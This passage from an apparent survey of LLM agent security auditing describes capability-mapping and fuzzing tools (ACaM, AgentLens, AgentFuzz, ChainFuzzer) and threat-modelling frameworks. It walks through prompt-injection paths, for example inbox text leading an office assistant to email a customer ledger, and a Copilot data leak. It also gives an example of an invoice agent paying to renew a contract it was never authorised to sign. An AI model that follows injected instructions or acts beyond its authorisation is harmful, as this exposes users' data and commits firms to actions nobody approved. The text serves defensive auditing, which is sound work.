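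So the two studies only loosely support a range of 10% to 13%, and neither figure measures how often tools hide dangerous behaviour. The most common type of mismatch in Shi and colleagues' data is overclaiming (35%), which often just means that a tool can't do something it advertises. Undeclared side effects account for 25%. Overclaiming can still be dangerous when the missing function is a safeguard. According to its description, one trading tool required the user to approve each order, but its code sent orders straight to the exchange. Another tool, described as converting a "local PDF file", uploaded the file to an outside service. Li and colleagues found a server for a brokerage whose documentation didn't mention that it could place and cancel trades.

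Existing scanners mostly miss mismatches between a tool's description and its code. Of 197 tools with mismatches confirmed by people, Snyk's Agent Scan gave a medium or higher alert for 50, and Semgrep flagged five. Neither scanner was built to compare the two.

Many mismatches are accidents, such as a description that nobody updated, but a hostile developer can also create one deliberately. At the 2026 NDSS security symposium, Li, Cui and colleagues presented a study of how hostile tools can harvest or corrupt the data of other tools in the same agent.

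Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *My Credentials, Please*, use the term *filesystem capability laundering* for a tool that reaches files outside the scope its description implies. They confirmed 150 cases in MCP servers by running them. In one case in Anthropic's Git server, disclosing a file from outside the project required calls to two tools. One tool staged the file, which marked it for the next saved version of the project, and the other displayed what had been staged.

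### Components, channels and labels

ACaM (Automated Capability Modeling) builds its map from an agent's source code before deployment. Santra and colleagues explain it with an example agent that has two tools. `get_news` fetches headlines. It reads an access token for the news service, stores it in a shared dictionary called `STATE` alongside the user's language preference, and sends it to the service to log in. `sync_prefs` sends everything in `STATE` to a server that stores preferences, so that server also receives the token, which it doesn't need.

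AgentRaft's graph would probably have no arrow between these tools, because `sync_prefs` takes no input and the token isn't in the headlines that `get_news` returns.

ACaM's first stage divides the program into *components* and *conduits*. Components are pieces of program logic: the tools, their helper functions, and the main loop that calls the model. The model is also included, though it has no code to read. Conduits are channels through which data enters or leaves a function, such as files, network requests and shared memory. Fixed rules recognise most conduits, and a language model reviews the results and adds any that the rules missed.

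Each channel gets a starting label, which is PUBLIC, INTERNAL or SECRET:

| Channel | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The setting that holds the news token | SECRET | Its name indicates a credential |
| `STATE` | INTERNAL | This is the default for shared memory |
| Request to the news service | PUBLIC | Outsiders may control network data |
| Request to the preferences server | PUBLIC | Outsiders may control network data |

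The language model also proposes a label for each channel, and ACaM keeps the higher of the two:

$$\tau(d) = \max\big(\tau_{\text{rules}}(d),\ \tau_{\text{model}}(d)\big), \qquad \text{PUBLIC} < \text{INTERNAL} < \text{SECRET}$$

The model can raise a label but never lower one. This rule protects against leaks, but a single scale can't also keep track of untrusted data. A web page would be labelled PUBLIC, the lowest label, so if a program combined it with a password, the result would be labelled SECRET, and the label would no longer show that some of the data came from the web. ACaM avoids this by tracking secrets and untrusted data separately.

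### What the code settles and what a model fills in

Next, ACaM prepares a list of questions about each component. Nineteen questions are the same for every agent, including whether the component reads a secret, writes files or runs generated code. A language model then proposes extra questions for each agent. For the news agent, one such question is whether a secret passes between the tools through shared memory. Nearly all the answers start as UNKNOWN.

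Static analysis then follows the labels through the code, processing the components that write to a channel before those that read from it. When `get_news` puts the token into `STATE`, the label on that entry rises from INTERNAL to SECRET. ACaM tracks each entry separately, so the language preference stays INTERNAL. When the analysis reaches `sync_prefs`, it has already recorded that the tool reads a secret that `get_news` put in `STATE`.

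Some answers follow from the code alone. `get_news` reads the token directly, so ACaM fixes "reads a secret" at yes, and the language model can't change it. The model receives the facts about the component and answers only the remaining questions, such as whether a check on a variable enforces a privilege or only selects a language. It also classifies `get_news` as not leaking the token, because the news service needs the token for login.

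Some answers depend on another component. ACaM records these as conditions instead of guessing. Let $\varphi_1$ be the condition that `get_news` writes a SECRET value into `STATE`, and $\varphi_2$ the condition that `sync_prefs` may leak a secret:

| Question | After the model's answers | Final value |
|---|---|---|
| Does `get_news` read a secret? | Yes | Yes |
| May `get_news` leak a secret? | No | No |
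| Does `get_news` take part in a relay? | No, unless $\varphi_2$ | Yes |
| Does `sync_prefs` read a secret? | No, unless $\varphi_1$ | Yes |
| May `sync_prefs` leak a secret? | No, unless $\varphi_1$ | Yes |
| Does `sync_prefs` take part in a relay? | No, unless $\varphi_1$ | Yes |

The last stage works in rounds and stops when a round changes nothing. In the first round, ACaM finds that $\varphi_1$ is true, so all three answers for `sync_prefs` become yes. That makes $\varphi_2$ true, which settles the remaining answer for `get_news`. Settled answers never reopen, so the process must end after at most $k$ rounds that change anything, where $k$ is the number of answers open at the start.

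ACaM then searches the map for dangerous patterns, without using a language model. One such pattern is a path from a SECRET channel to an outside destination through components that may leak secrets. In the example, this search returns the whole chain, from the token's setting through `get_news`, `STATE` and `sync_prefs` to the preferences server.

Santra and colleagues emphasise that no model output can override a fact that static analysis has established, such as "`get_news` reads the token". But a leak also depends on whether the recipient has a legitimate use for the secret, and ACaM relies on the model to assess that. If the model wrongly classified the preferences server as needing the token, ACaM could miss the leak.

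The starting labels matter just as much for the office assistant. ACaM would treat everything that `query_accounts` returns to the model as available to `send_email`. But its fixed rules mark credentials as secret, and they wouldn't count a customer ledger as a credential. Unless the model raised the ledger's label, a search for leaked secrets could miss the firm's most obvious problem, which is that the assistant could email the ledger to someone outside the firm.

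The three maps differ mainly in how they connect tools:

| Method | When are two tools connected? | Where does the information come from? | Does it run the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic flow analysis | When the model might call them in sequence | Properties assigned to each tool | No, but it can use recorded runs |
| AgentRaft | When one tool's output could supply the other's input | Data types and descriptions, then test runs | Yes |
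| ACaM | When data can pass through the model or a shared channel | Source code | No |

A whole-agent map can also reveal a tool that causes problems when the agent calls it repeatedly. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, used such a map to look for loops of model and tool calls with no effective limit, and confirmed 68 in 47 open-source projects. An office assistant with this flaw might keep sending Harlow the same reminder.

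### Planted chains and real agents

Santra and colleagues collected 43 agents from GitHub, with an average of about six tools each. Nine of the 43 combine several agents in one system. To measure accuracy, they annotated 24 agents by hand: 10 from the collection and 14 altered copies of those 10, each with one or two hidden leaks added. They left the tools' descriptions unchanged, so the descriptions did not reveal the leaks.

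ACaM's answers to the 19 standard questions scored 98.3% on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each possible answer. Most of that accuracy comes from its static analysis, which scored 93.4% alone. Language models alone scored 81.4%, even counting only the best result for each agent from 12 combinations of model and prompt. Adding the language model to the static analysis raises the score more on the altered agents (from 92.3% to 99.3%) than on the originals (from 94.4% to 97.3%).

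In another test, each method had to reconstruct the planted leaks. The researchers broke each leak into seven facts, including which secret escapes, where the program reads it, the sequence of functions it passes through, and how it leaves. A method got one point for each correct fact and half a point for a partly correct one, divided by seven:

| Method | Mean score |
|---|---|
| ACaM | 0.980 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | 0.903 |
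| Claude Opus 4.8 alone | 0.888 |
| Pysa, a static analyser | 0.342 |
| Semgrep | 0.265 |

The language models scored only slightly below ACaM, and most of the gap came from the sequence of functions. The models usually named the secret and the exit correctly but failed to give the full sequence 40% of the time, compared with 7% for ACaM. A method that gets everything right except the sequence still scores 6/7, or 0.857. The sequence is the most useful fact, however, because without it an auditor would know that a secret escapes but not which functions to fix.

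The test probably favours ACaM somewhat. ACaM's developers designed both the leaks and the scoring, which has no penalty for reporting chains that don't exist. Pysa and Semgrep were also unlikely to score well, since neither was built to represent a model that chooses tools. Adding a crude stand-in for the model lowered Pysa's score to 0.225.

Santra and colleagues then ran ACaM on all 43 agents without planting anything. It found 107 paths to code execution and 16 that exposed credentials, and the researchers confirmed by hand that all 123 exist in the code. There are fewer separate flaws than paths, because several paths can lead to the same operation. In one agent, five paths reached the same unrestricted Python interpreter.

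ACaM also reported about 1,800 less severe paths, of which 1,692 were possible routes for indirect prompt injection. Such a path exists wherever outside text can reach the model, so almost any agent that reads email or web pages will have some. A language model, not a person, checked these findings and accepted 99.4% of the high-severity candidates. Because it rejected so few, the check does little to show which paths deserve attention.

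The researchers built working demonstrations for ten of the critical and high-severity findings, in nine agents, and ran them on their own machines with synthetic data. Six let an attacker run code. Seven needed only public input, such as a question to the agent or a page it fetched, while three needed write access to files that the agent used. The researchers chose which findings to try, so the ten successes can't be used to estimate how many of the rest would work. They reported all ten to the maintainers.

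An analysis costs about 77 cents and takes about a minute per agent, so a developer could afford to repeat it after every major change. The results vary slightly between runs. In 15 repetitions, between 0.5% and 2% of the answers changed.

### "Unknown" is not "safe"

ACaM returns UNKNOWN rather than no when it can't determine what a piece of code does or when a condition never settles. It combines results by the rules of three-valued logic. One yes makes an "or" yes, and one no makes an "and" no. Otherwise, any UNKNOWN makes the result UNKNOWN. For example, if ACaM couldn't determine whether `get_news` stores a secret in `STATE`, it would return UNKNOWN for whether `sync_prefs` may leak one, because "no or UNKNOWN" is UNKNOWN.

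If a developer disguises a tool's code, the audit report should show many unknowns rather than a clean result. The auditor has to treat those unknowns as unfinished work, because a summary that counted only the yes answers would make the agent with the least readable code look the safest.

When a program builds a file name while running, ACaM can't tell which file the name refers to, so it labels the file INTERNAL. Santra and colleagues chose this label because marking every such file SECRET would produce too many false alarms, but they acknowledge that their choice can hide real leaks. For example, ACaM could miss a tool that builds the path to a password file from two pieces of text.

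ACaM analyzes only Python and, like the tools that trace backward, doesn't cover remote MCP servers. It also doesn't cover code that changes itself after deployment. Santra and colleagues assume an adversary who hides a capability behind a harmless description, not one who writes code to defeat static analysis.

Other design choices make ACaM report too much. It records when a program cleans or filters data but never lowers the data's label, because whether the cleaning is enough depends on where the data goes. It also assumes that the model may call any tool after any other, so once a secret enters the conversation, ACaM treats every tool the model can call as a possible recipient, including tools the model would never call with that data.

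## Testing whether a suspected path can be reached

A map of the office assistant shows a path from `read_inbox` through `query_accounts` to `send_email`, but the running assistant may never take it. When a stranger emails to ask for ledger entries, the model may just mention the request to the bookkeeper without calling any tool. The path may also depend on a state that doesn't exist yet, such as a customer file that the bookkeeper has to open before `query_accounts` returns anything. And if the model does call `send_email`, a guard such as a mail server that refuses unknown recipients may stop the message.

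To test whether a suspected path can be reached, auditors run the agent in a test environment, try to make it follow the path, and check for an effect outside the model. Ying, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentTriage* that a planned call doesn't prove that an operation took place. They also don't count an operation that merely failed as a successful defence. For example, `send_email` might fail because the mail server was down during the test, but it would still be unguarded.

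### Attaching weaknesses and guards to the map

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTLENS*, built a program that draws the map and then runs the tests. AgentLens is meant for developers checking an agent before release, so it has access to the source code, settings and prompts. It works in six steps:

1. It builds a graph of the agent's components, such as tools, memory and the functions that call the model. The links show which component calls another, passes it data or decides whether it runs.
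2. It attaches known weaknesses and existing guards to the components.
3. It searches for paths from *entry points*, where outside content can come in, to critical operations such as running a command or writing a file.
4. It removes duplicate paths.
5. It ranks the rest.
6. It generates test inputs for each path and runs them on the agent, with the agent's usual guards in place.

After the second step, the graph is:

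$$G_a = (N_p, E_p) \cup (\mathcal{W}, \mathcal{G})$$

The set $N_p$ contains the components, and $E_p$ contains the links between them. $\mathcal{W}$ contains the weaknesses, each recorded as a component, a category and a description. $\mathcal{G}$ contains the guards, each recorded as a component, a mechanism and a rule. For the office assistant, one weakness might be "`send_email`, missing input check, accepts any recipient". If the developers added a check, the matching guard would be "`send_email`, input validation, recipient must be on the customer list".

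AgentLens looks for weaknesses by searching public vulnerability databases for flaws in similar components. Lv and colleagues excluded reports about the agent versions they were testing. The coding agent Claude Code also scans the source code for weaknesses, using ten sets of detection rules based on a list of agent risks from the software security foundation OWASP. AgentLens collects guards from prompts, settings, permission checks and approval steps.

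An agent's loop can call the same tools in many orders, so the search produces many near-copies. AgentLens drops any path contained in another. When several paths share an entry point, a critical operation and the same weaknesses, it keeps only one, without comparing their guards. If one route to `send_email` included an approval step and another route with the same weaknesses avoided it, AgentLens could keep the guarded route and discard the unguarded one. Lv and colleagues don't discuss this possibility.

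### Which path to test first

AgentLens gives each remaining path $p$ a priority:

$$\mathrm{Priority}(p) = 0.7\,\frac{V(p)}{\max_q V(q)} - 0.3\,\frac{L(p)}{\max_q L(q)}$$

$V(p)$ is the sum of the severity scores of all weaknesses on the path, and $L(p)$ is its length. AgentLens divides each by its largest value among the remaining paths, so both fractions lie between 0 and 1. Length counts against a path because each extra component is another place where the run can go wrong.

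Suppose the search leaves two invented paths:

| Path | Severity | Length | Calculation | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 6 | 0.7 × 9/9 − 0.3 × 6/6 | 0.40 |
| B | 6 | 3 | 0.7 × 6/9 − 0.3 × 3/6 | 0.32 |

An auditor with time for only one test would choose path A. But the scores depend on which other paths are in the set. If the search also found a path with severity 18 and length 6, A's score would fall to 0.05 and B's to 0.08, so B would rank above A even though neither path had changed.

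Adding up severities also makes three minor weaknesses scored 3 each count as much as one serious weakness scored 9. Lv and colleagues set the weights by experiment. They then tested every remaining path, so their results can't show whether the formula ranks the real flaws near the top.

### Seventy paths in five coding agents

Lv and colleagues ran AgentLens on five open-source coding agents. They limited each test to five turns and decided beforehand what would count as a violation for each kind of flaw. Security experts then reviewed the findings by hand.

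| Agent | Lines of code | Components with a suspected weakness | Paths | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aider | 38,246 | 60 | 19 | 8 |
| MetaGPT | 89,012 | 83 | 12 | 6 |
| Goose | 106,905 | 303 | 12 | 12 |
| Cline | 193,577 | 58 | 16 | 8 |
| Roo-Code | 385,891 | 31 | 11 | 10 |
| Total | 813,631 | 535 | 70 | 44 |

Audits took about 40 minutes per agent on average. The number of suspected weaknesses was a poor predictor of the number of paths. Goose had five times as many flagged components as Aider but fewer paths.

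There were 44 confirmed vulnerabilities for 70 paths, or 63%. Lv and colleagues don't explain what happened on the paths that yielded nothing, so a developer can't tell whether a guard stopped the test or the test was poor. They report using Python's own parser, which can't read the TypeScript of Cline and Roo-Code or the Rust of Goose. They don't explain how they built the graphs for those three agents.

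In one confirmed case, Aider could fetch an address inside a private network. Aider asked the user to confirm the request, and a map would have made that confirmation look like a guard, but the code never checked where the address led.

Twelve of the 44 vulnerabilities have CVE numbers, which are public identifiers for disclosed security flaws. A CVE number makes a flaw easier to track, but it doesn't mean the flaw is serious or anyone has fixed it. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) record for the Aider case, *CVE-2026-10177 Detail* (2026), gives a severity of 2.1 out of 10. That score comes from another database, VulDB, because the NVD hadn't made its own assessment. A fix was still awaiting acceptance at the end of May. The record also places the flaw in a file that Aider wrote during the test, while Lv and colleagues trace it to Aider's own code for fetching web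 pages.

Five of the twelve are in Roo-Code. Its maintainers had already archived the project and advise against using it, according to *CVE-2026-81837* (2026), a record from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. Another three are in MetaGPT, whose maintainers didn't respond to early notice of one of the three, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-19058* (2026).

Nobody has a full list of the flaws in these five agents, so the 44 that AgentLens found don't show how many it missed. To estimate that, Lv and colleagues tested it on 20 published flaws in OpenClaw, the local agent that Zhang, Li and colleagues had audited with ClawAudit. AgentLens found 15 of them and reported no false ones. On its own, Claude Opus 4.6, the model AgentLens uses, found none in one attempt and two in each of two others, so the model's memory of published flaws probably explains little of the result.

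With a sample of only 20, though, the 95% confidence interval for the 75% runs from about 51% to 91%. Lv and colleagues also chose flaws they could reproduce on Linux, and such flaws may be easier than most to confirm by testing.

### Three tools on the same two agents

AgentFuzz, an earlier program presented in *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), also tests agents by running them. It uses *fuzzing*, which means running a program on many generated inputs and watching for failures. AgentFuzz starts from a list of sinks, traces the chains of function calls that lead to each one, and generates a request in ordinary language for each chain. It then runs the agent on the request, records how close the run came to the sink, and revises the request accordingly. It spends up to five minutes on each place in the code that calls a sink.

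AgentFuzz, which tests suspected paths by running the agent, examined 828 such places in 20 open-source agents with web services. It reported 34 vulnerabilities in 14 agents, all of them real. LLMSmith, which only follows function calls through the code, found ten of the 34 and raised 332 false alarms.

Lv and colleagues compared AgentLens with AgentFuzz and with Agent Audit, the static scanner for code and configuration files. They used Aider and Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and counted the vulnerabilities that they could confirm by hand:

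| Agent | AgentLens | AgentFuzz | Agent Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| Aider | 8 | 0 | 3 |

Agent Audit flagged dummy keys in test files, which are harmless when the agent runs. But it also found three confirmed flaws in Aider, which shows that a static scan can find flaws that a dynamic test misses.

AgentFuzz found 171 call chains in Aider's code, leading to 44 sinks. Lv and colleagues removed chains outside Aider's normal operation, such as those in maintenance scripts, and chains that gave an attacker no meaningful way in. AgentFuzz generated 30 starting requests from the remaining chains, but none of these requests led the running agent to a sink.

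A likely reason is that AgentFuzz looks for flaws that a single request can trigger. A coding agent can perform some operations only after earlier steps, such as reading a file or agreeing on a change. AgentLens spreads its tests over several turns, and it found fewer flaws in Aider when Lv and colleagues removed that feature.

AgentLens's developers ran this comparison, and some of the conditions favoured their program. Liu, Zhang and colleagues designed AgentFuzz for agents that strangers can reach through a web service, while Aider runs in a programmer's terminal. Lv and colleagues followed the earlier paper's settings where they could. If that included the model, AgentFuzz was using GPT-4o, which is much older than Claude Opus 4.6.

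However, AgentFuzz's developers also found three flaws in Langflow with it, which suggests that Lv and colleagues ran it properly. The results are reasonable evidence that tests over several turns can reach flaws that single requests miss, but they cover only two agents, too few to show much about how large the advantage usually is.

### Getting an agent to follow a chain of tools

*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) tests workflows in which one tool's output feeds another. For example, an agent might download a file with one tool, save it with a second and run it with a third. ChainFuzzer starts from tools that contain a sink and works backward to the tools that could supply their data. A language model then discards sequences that make no sense as a task.

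This produced 2,388 candidate chains in 20 open-source agent projects with 998 tools. Wu and colleagues got the agents to complete 2,213 of them in all five runs. They confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the projects, and 302 of these (83%) required more than one tool.

ChainFuzzer also measured how often agents completed planned chains in a sample of 200. The first request for each chain listed the steps in order, but the agents completed the chain in only 27% of runs. Sometimes a file or password that a later step needed didn't exist, or the model passed the wrong argument. In other runs, the agent stopped to ask for approval, or the model picked a different tool. ChainFuzzer compared each failed run with the plan and revised the request to fix the problem. After these revisions, the agents completed the chains in 95% of runs.

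The 95% shows that the chains are possible but doesn't measure how common they are. A bookkeeper who asks for a reminder doesn't dictate a sequence of tools. A stranger who can only send an email has less control than the person typing the request. The harmful input came from the user in 225 of the 365 vulnerabilities and from outside content, such as a web page, in the other 140.

The total of 365 also depends on how Wu and colleagues counted. Only 199 tools contained a sink, so some must account for several vulnerabilities, and one repair might remove more than one. For the 121 vulnerabilities that involve system commands, Wu and colleagues counted a test as successful once text the tester could influence reached the function that runs commands, without requiring evidence of what the command then did. Some of these cases may be intended behaviour in an agent built to run commands, as most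 of the cases Cui reproduced were.

### What a failed test leaves open

A flaw may still exist when a test doesn't trigger it, because the auditor has tried only certain inputs, on one model and in one environment, over a limited number of runs. When Wu and colleagues switched off the step that repairs requests, ChainFuzzer confirmed 96 vulnerabilities instead of 365 in the same agents. An auditor using the weaker version would have missed the other 269.

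Liu, Zhang and colleagues checked some of AgentFuzz's negative results directly. They took a random 83 of the places that AgentFuzz had judged safe and read the code:

| What the code showed | Places |
|---|---|
| The user couldn't influence the data reaching the sink | 78 |
| A guard blocked harmful data | 4 |
| A real vulnerability that AgentFuzz had missed | 1 |

The missed flaw, in the agent Devika, needed two interactions in the same chat session, which AgentFuzz doesn't test. This was one miss in 83, but AgentFuzz had passed nearly 800 places. At the same rate, it would have missed about ten vulnerabilities, and its recall would be roughly 77% instead of the reported 97%. That estimate rests on a single case, so the true number of misses could be anywhere from one to 50.

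Chance matters too, because a model can respond differently to the same input. If a test triggers a flaw with probability $q$ on each run, and the runs are independent, the probability that $n$ runs all miss it is:

$$P(\text{all miss}) = (1 - q)^n$$

Weng and colleagues triggered the code-block flaw in Codewhale once in ten runs. If the true rate is 10%, an auditor who does five runs has a 59% chance of missing the flaw and would need 29 runs to bring that chance below 5%. AgentLens's results varied less. It found eight vulnerabilities in Aider in one of five runs and seven in each of the other four. But all five runs used the same graph, so they don't measure any variation in how AgentLens builds it.

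A test environment can also hide a flaw. Wu and colleagues give the example of a network that blocks outgoing requests, where a test for harmful requests fails however weak the agent's own code is. That negative result doesn't carry over to a live system that allows such requests. A negative result also doesn't carry over to a different model, since the original model's refusal may have been the only thing that stopped the test.

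Auditors can make negative results more useful by separating the different kinds. In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) tested 394 suspected weaknesses in ordinary Python programs and reported 120 as confirmed, 20 as partly confirmed, 208 as not triggered and 46 as inconclusive because they couldn't be tested reliably. They state that "not triggered" doesn't make a suspected weakness a false alarm. For the office assistant, instead of writing "safe", an auditor could record "`send_email`: not triggered in 30 runs, outgoing mail enabled, no approval step", so that the next auditor knows what to try differently.

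## Threat modelling and ranking of risks

By this stage, an auditor of the office assistant has a list of tools, code traces, a map of combinations and a record of which paths the tests could trigger. A threat model brings these together in one account of what could go wrong, which helps the firm decide what to fix first.

### Drawing the crossings

Threat modelling usually starts with a *data-flow diagram*, which shows outside entities (people and systems beyond the firm's control), processes that handle data, stores that hold it, and the flows between them. In the office assistant, the firm's correspondents are outside entities, the mailbox and ledger are stores, and the harness, model and tools are processes. The auditor marks the trust boundaries and, wherever a flow crosses one, asks what could go wrong and what would stop it.

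Nagaraja and Bahsi (2025), in *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System*, drew such a diagram for a medical assistant, with five entities, seven processes, four stores and 33 flows. They classified the language model as a process rather than a store, partly because the standard checklist for stores leaves out impersonation and privilege escalation.

The placement of the boundaries also affects what an auditor finds. Nagaraja and Bahsi concentrate on flows that cross a boundary and generally don't analyse components inside one. If an auditor put the office assistant's model and tools inside the same boundary, a call to `send_email` would cross no boundary and the auditor might miss it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) avoid this in *SoK*, a review of attacks on agents, by treating the model as an untrusted code generator. They put a boundary between its output and anything that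 executes it, which is where the points of action are.

For the office assistant's two sinks, the result might look like this:

| Crossing | What could go wrong | Existing guard |
|---|---|---|
| Model to `send_email` | The model picks the wrong recipient or includes ledger entries the recipient shouldn't see | None |
| `send_email` to the outside world | A message goes out in the bookkeeper's name, and the firm can't recall it | None |
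| Model to `run_command` | The command does something other than convert a spreadsheet | None |
| `run_command` to the server | The command deletes files, reads the ledger or contacts another machine | Only the limits on the server account |

OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends also recording the task the agent is authorised to do, an owner for each serious effect, and the changes that should trigger another review. For example, an update may give a read-only tool the ability to write data, which would make the table out of date.

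### STRIDE, and harm from permitted steps

Microsoft's STRIDE checklist helps auditors think of things that could go wrong. Its name comes from the initials of six types of threat:

| Threat | Example in the office assistant |
|---|---|
| Spoofing (pretending to be someone else) | A stranger writes to the mailbox in Harlow Ltd's name |
| Tampering (changing data or code without permission) | A command alters the ledger's files |
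| Repudiation (denying an action that nobody can prove) | The firm can't tell whether the bookkeeper or the model chose a recipient |
| Information disclosure | A stranger receives ledger entries |
| Denial of service | A command fills the server's disk |
| Elevation of privilege | A temporary clerk reads other regions' accounts through the assistant |

Prompt injection has no row of its own because it can lead to any of the six STRIDE threats. *STRIDE-AI* (2026) keeps the six categories but broadens them, so that tampering includes contaminating training data and elevation of privilege includes persuading a model to ignore its restrictions.

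Critics object that auditors who apply the checklist to one component at a time can miss harm caused by a combination of permitted steps. Schneider illustrates this in *Every Component Passed Review* with a June 2025 flaw in Microsoft's Copilot. Researchers showed that an email nobody had opened could make Copilot leak data when the user later asked for a summary of recent messages. According to Schneider, the email intake, retrieval system, model call and tool connections had all passed review.

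But the data left through the display of Copilot's reply, and Schneider's list of reviewed components doesn't include the display. Google's *Focus on Agents*, a map of agent risks, classes the display of replies as a critical security boundary, so a component review that covered the display might have caught the flaw. The office assistant's closing prose also becomes a point of action if the bookkeeper's program fetches anything from the web to display it, although the prose seemed to cause no operation.

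OpenAI's guide gives a better example of the objection. An agent that processes invoices notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and pays to renew it. The vendor and the amount may be within the rules, and the payment system works correctly, but the firm never authorised the agent to sign a contract. Reviewing the payment tool alone would not reveal this problem.

The objection applies mainly to reviewing components separately. An auditor can still follow a chain across the whole diagram and apply STRIDE's six categories to its final effect. Schneider keeps STRIDE for individual components and adds five zones: inputs, planning, tool execution, memory, and messages between agents. The auditor answers specific questions at each hand-off between zones. Between planning and tool execution, for example, the auditor checks whether the agent's access is limited to the current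 task.

### Frameworks built for agents

MAESTRO, which Ken Huang published through the Cloud Security Alliance in 2025, divides an agent system into seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the agent ecosystem. For each action, an auditor asks which layer a problem could start in and which others it could reach.

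The layers can be hard to apply consistently. Leath and Huang (2026), in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, place tool execution in layer 3 in one passage and layer 4 in another. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) needed their own rule for threats that alter tools or their descriptions in *Beyond the Mandate*, a study of Google's agent payments protocol. They assigned each such threat to a layer according to what it changed.

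OWASP offers lists of threats. OWASP published a reference guide to agent threats in February 2025, and OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) applied it to systems of several agents. In December, OWASP (2025) released a Top 10 for agents. An auditor can check each entry against the system under review:

| OWASP risk | Possible form in the office assistant |
|---|---|
| Goal hijack | A message in the inbox replaces the bookkeeper's task |
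| Tool misuse | `send_email` sends out ledger entries |
| Identity and privilege abuse | A clerk benefits from the service account's wider access |
| Supply chain | An outside supplier changes a tool |
| Unexpected code execution | `run_command` does more than convert a file |
| Memory and context poisoning | A false address for Harlow persists into later tasks |
| Insecure communication between agents | None, as there is only one agent |
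| Cascading failures | One misread balance sets off reminders to many customers |
| Exploitation of human trust | The bookkeeper approves a message without reading it |
| Rogue agents | Staff rely on another assistant that the firm never approved |

Some of these risks can arise without an attacker. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* includes ambiguous prompts and excessive privileges among the causes of tool misuse. The entries also overlap. One of Schneider's attack scenarios involves at least six of them, so counting the entries an agent matches is a poor way to measure how many separate problems it has.

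Google's simpler map has two main risks for agents, disclosure of sensitive data and "rogue actions", which Google defines as unintended actions with an accidental or malicious cause. An agent that emails the wrong "Mike" is one of its examples of an accidental rogue action. For each point of action, an auditor can ask whether the user approves it, whether the agent has only the permissions it needs, and whether anyone could reconstruct the action afterwards.

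Dehghantanha and Homayoun concentrate on routes. They draw a graph from untrusted inputs to privileged actions and describe five common paths through it. On one of them, the agent uses a tool to prepare the conditions for misusing another, and each step looks harmless alone. They also propose a measure called *privilege escalation distance*:

$$\mathrm{PED} = \min_{u \in U,\ \pi \in \Pi} \mathrm{dist}_G(u, \pi)$$

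$U$ is the set of untrusted inputs, $\Pi$ is the set of privileged actions, and the distance is the number of links on the shortest path between them in graph $G$. In the office assistant, text from the inbox reaches the model in one link and both `send_email` and `run_command` in two, so the measure can't show which tool is more dangerous.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun interpret a larger distance as more barriers, but a link is a barrier only if something checks what passes along it. If the firm added a second model that forwarded every request unchanged, the distance would rise to three, but the assistant would be no safer.

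### Do they find more threats?

Aviv and colleagues provide the best evidence on this. They used MAESTRO to build a catalogue of 48 threats to the payment protocol. They then ran STRIDE-GPT, a program that uses a language model to produce a STRIDE analysis, once for each of five ways of deploying the protocol. It produced 124 threat scenarios. Another language model compared these with the catalogue, and the researchers checked the matches by hand:

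| Coverage by STRIDE-GPT | Threats in the catalogue |
|---|---|
| Full | 19 |
| Partial | 13 |
| None | 16 |

Two outside security specialists confirmed that the 16 unmatched threats were valid and didn't duplicate the others. All 124 STRIDE-GPT scenarios matched something in the catalogue, so the STRIDE analysis added no new threats.

One automated STRIDE analysis missed a third of what a research team had found with MAESTRO, but the team also had more time and knew the protocol well, so MAESTRO may not have caused the difference. Repudiation is one of STRIDE's six categories, yet STRIDE-GPT missed four of the seven threats to accountability, which looks more like a shortcoming of the program than of the checklist. A fairer test would give similar teams the same system and amount of time but different frameworks.

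The count of 16 is also uncertain. The researchers reviewed the matches that the language model proposed but not the cases where it found none, and the specialists judged whether the threats were valid, not whether STRIDE-GPT had covered them. The true gap could therefore be smaller, but it could also be larger because both analyses started from the same description of the protocol's stages and security properties.

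The evidence for the other frameworks mostly shows that people can use them. Leath and Huang built MAESTRO into a scanner called TITO and ran it on an assistant with five tools. It found 24 assets, 169 data flows and nine threats in about three seconds, including a path with no permission check from user input through the model to a shell. But Huang created MAESTRO and Leath's scanner implements it, and they give no count of what the scanner found without MAESTRO. *Securing Agentic AI* (2025) argues that STRIDE misses an agent's reasoning and applies MAESTRO to a network-monitoring agent, but applying one framework can't show what an auditor would have missed with another.

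OWASP links its Top 10 to real incidents, which is evidence that the risks exist, and Google also gives examples. Dehghantanha and Homayoun graded the studies in their review, ranking peer-reviewed work that shared its materials highest and industry reports lowest. They found stronger evidence for attacks through tools and retrieved text than for defences against multi-agent threats. OWASP's release, Google's map and the review all lack a test of whether auditors find more threats by using them.

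### Sources, sinks and the Rule of Two

Two simpler approaches are based on what an attacker needs. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) states that a successful attack requires a source and a sink. "Source" here means only a way to influence the system, not a place where secret data enters.

The office assistant's ledger is therefore a source only if outsiders can write to it, for example through a notes field that customers fill in. If they can't, an auditor would first examine `read_inbox` paired with `send_email` and `read_inbox` paired with `run_command`.

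OpenAI argues that filtering inputs isn't enough, because recognising a well-written attack is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. It compares an agent to a customer service worker whose employer expects some callers to be dishonest and caps the refunds the worker can give. OpenAI likewise designs its sinks to limit the damage from a successful attack. For example, its Safe Url feature checks whether conversation data is about to be sent to a third party.

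Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar idea into a limit that developers can apply during design. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- **A**: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B**: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C**: it can change state or communicate externally.

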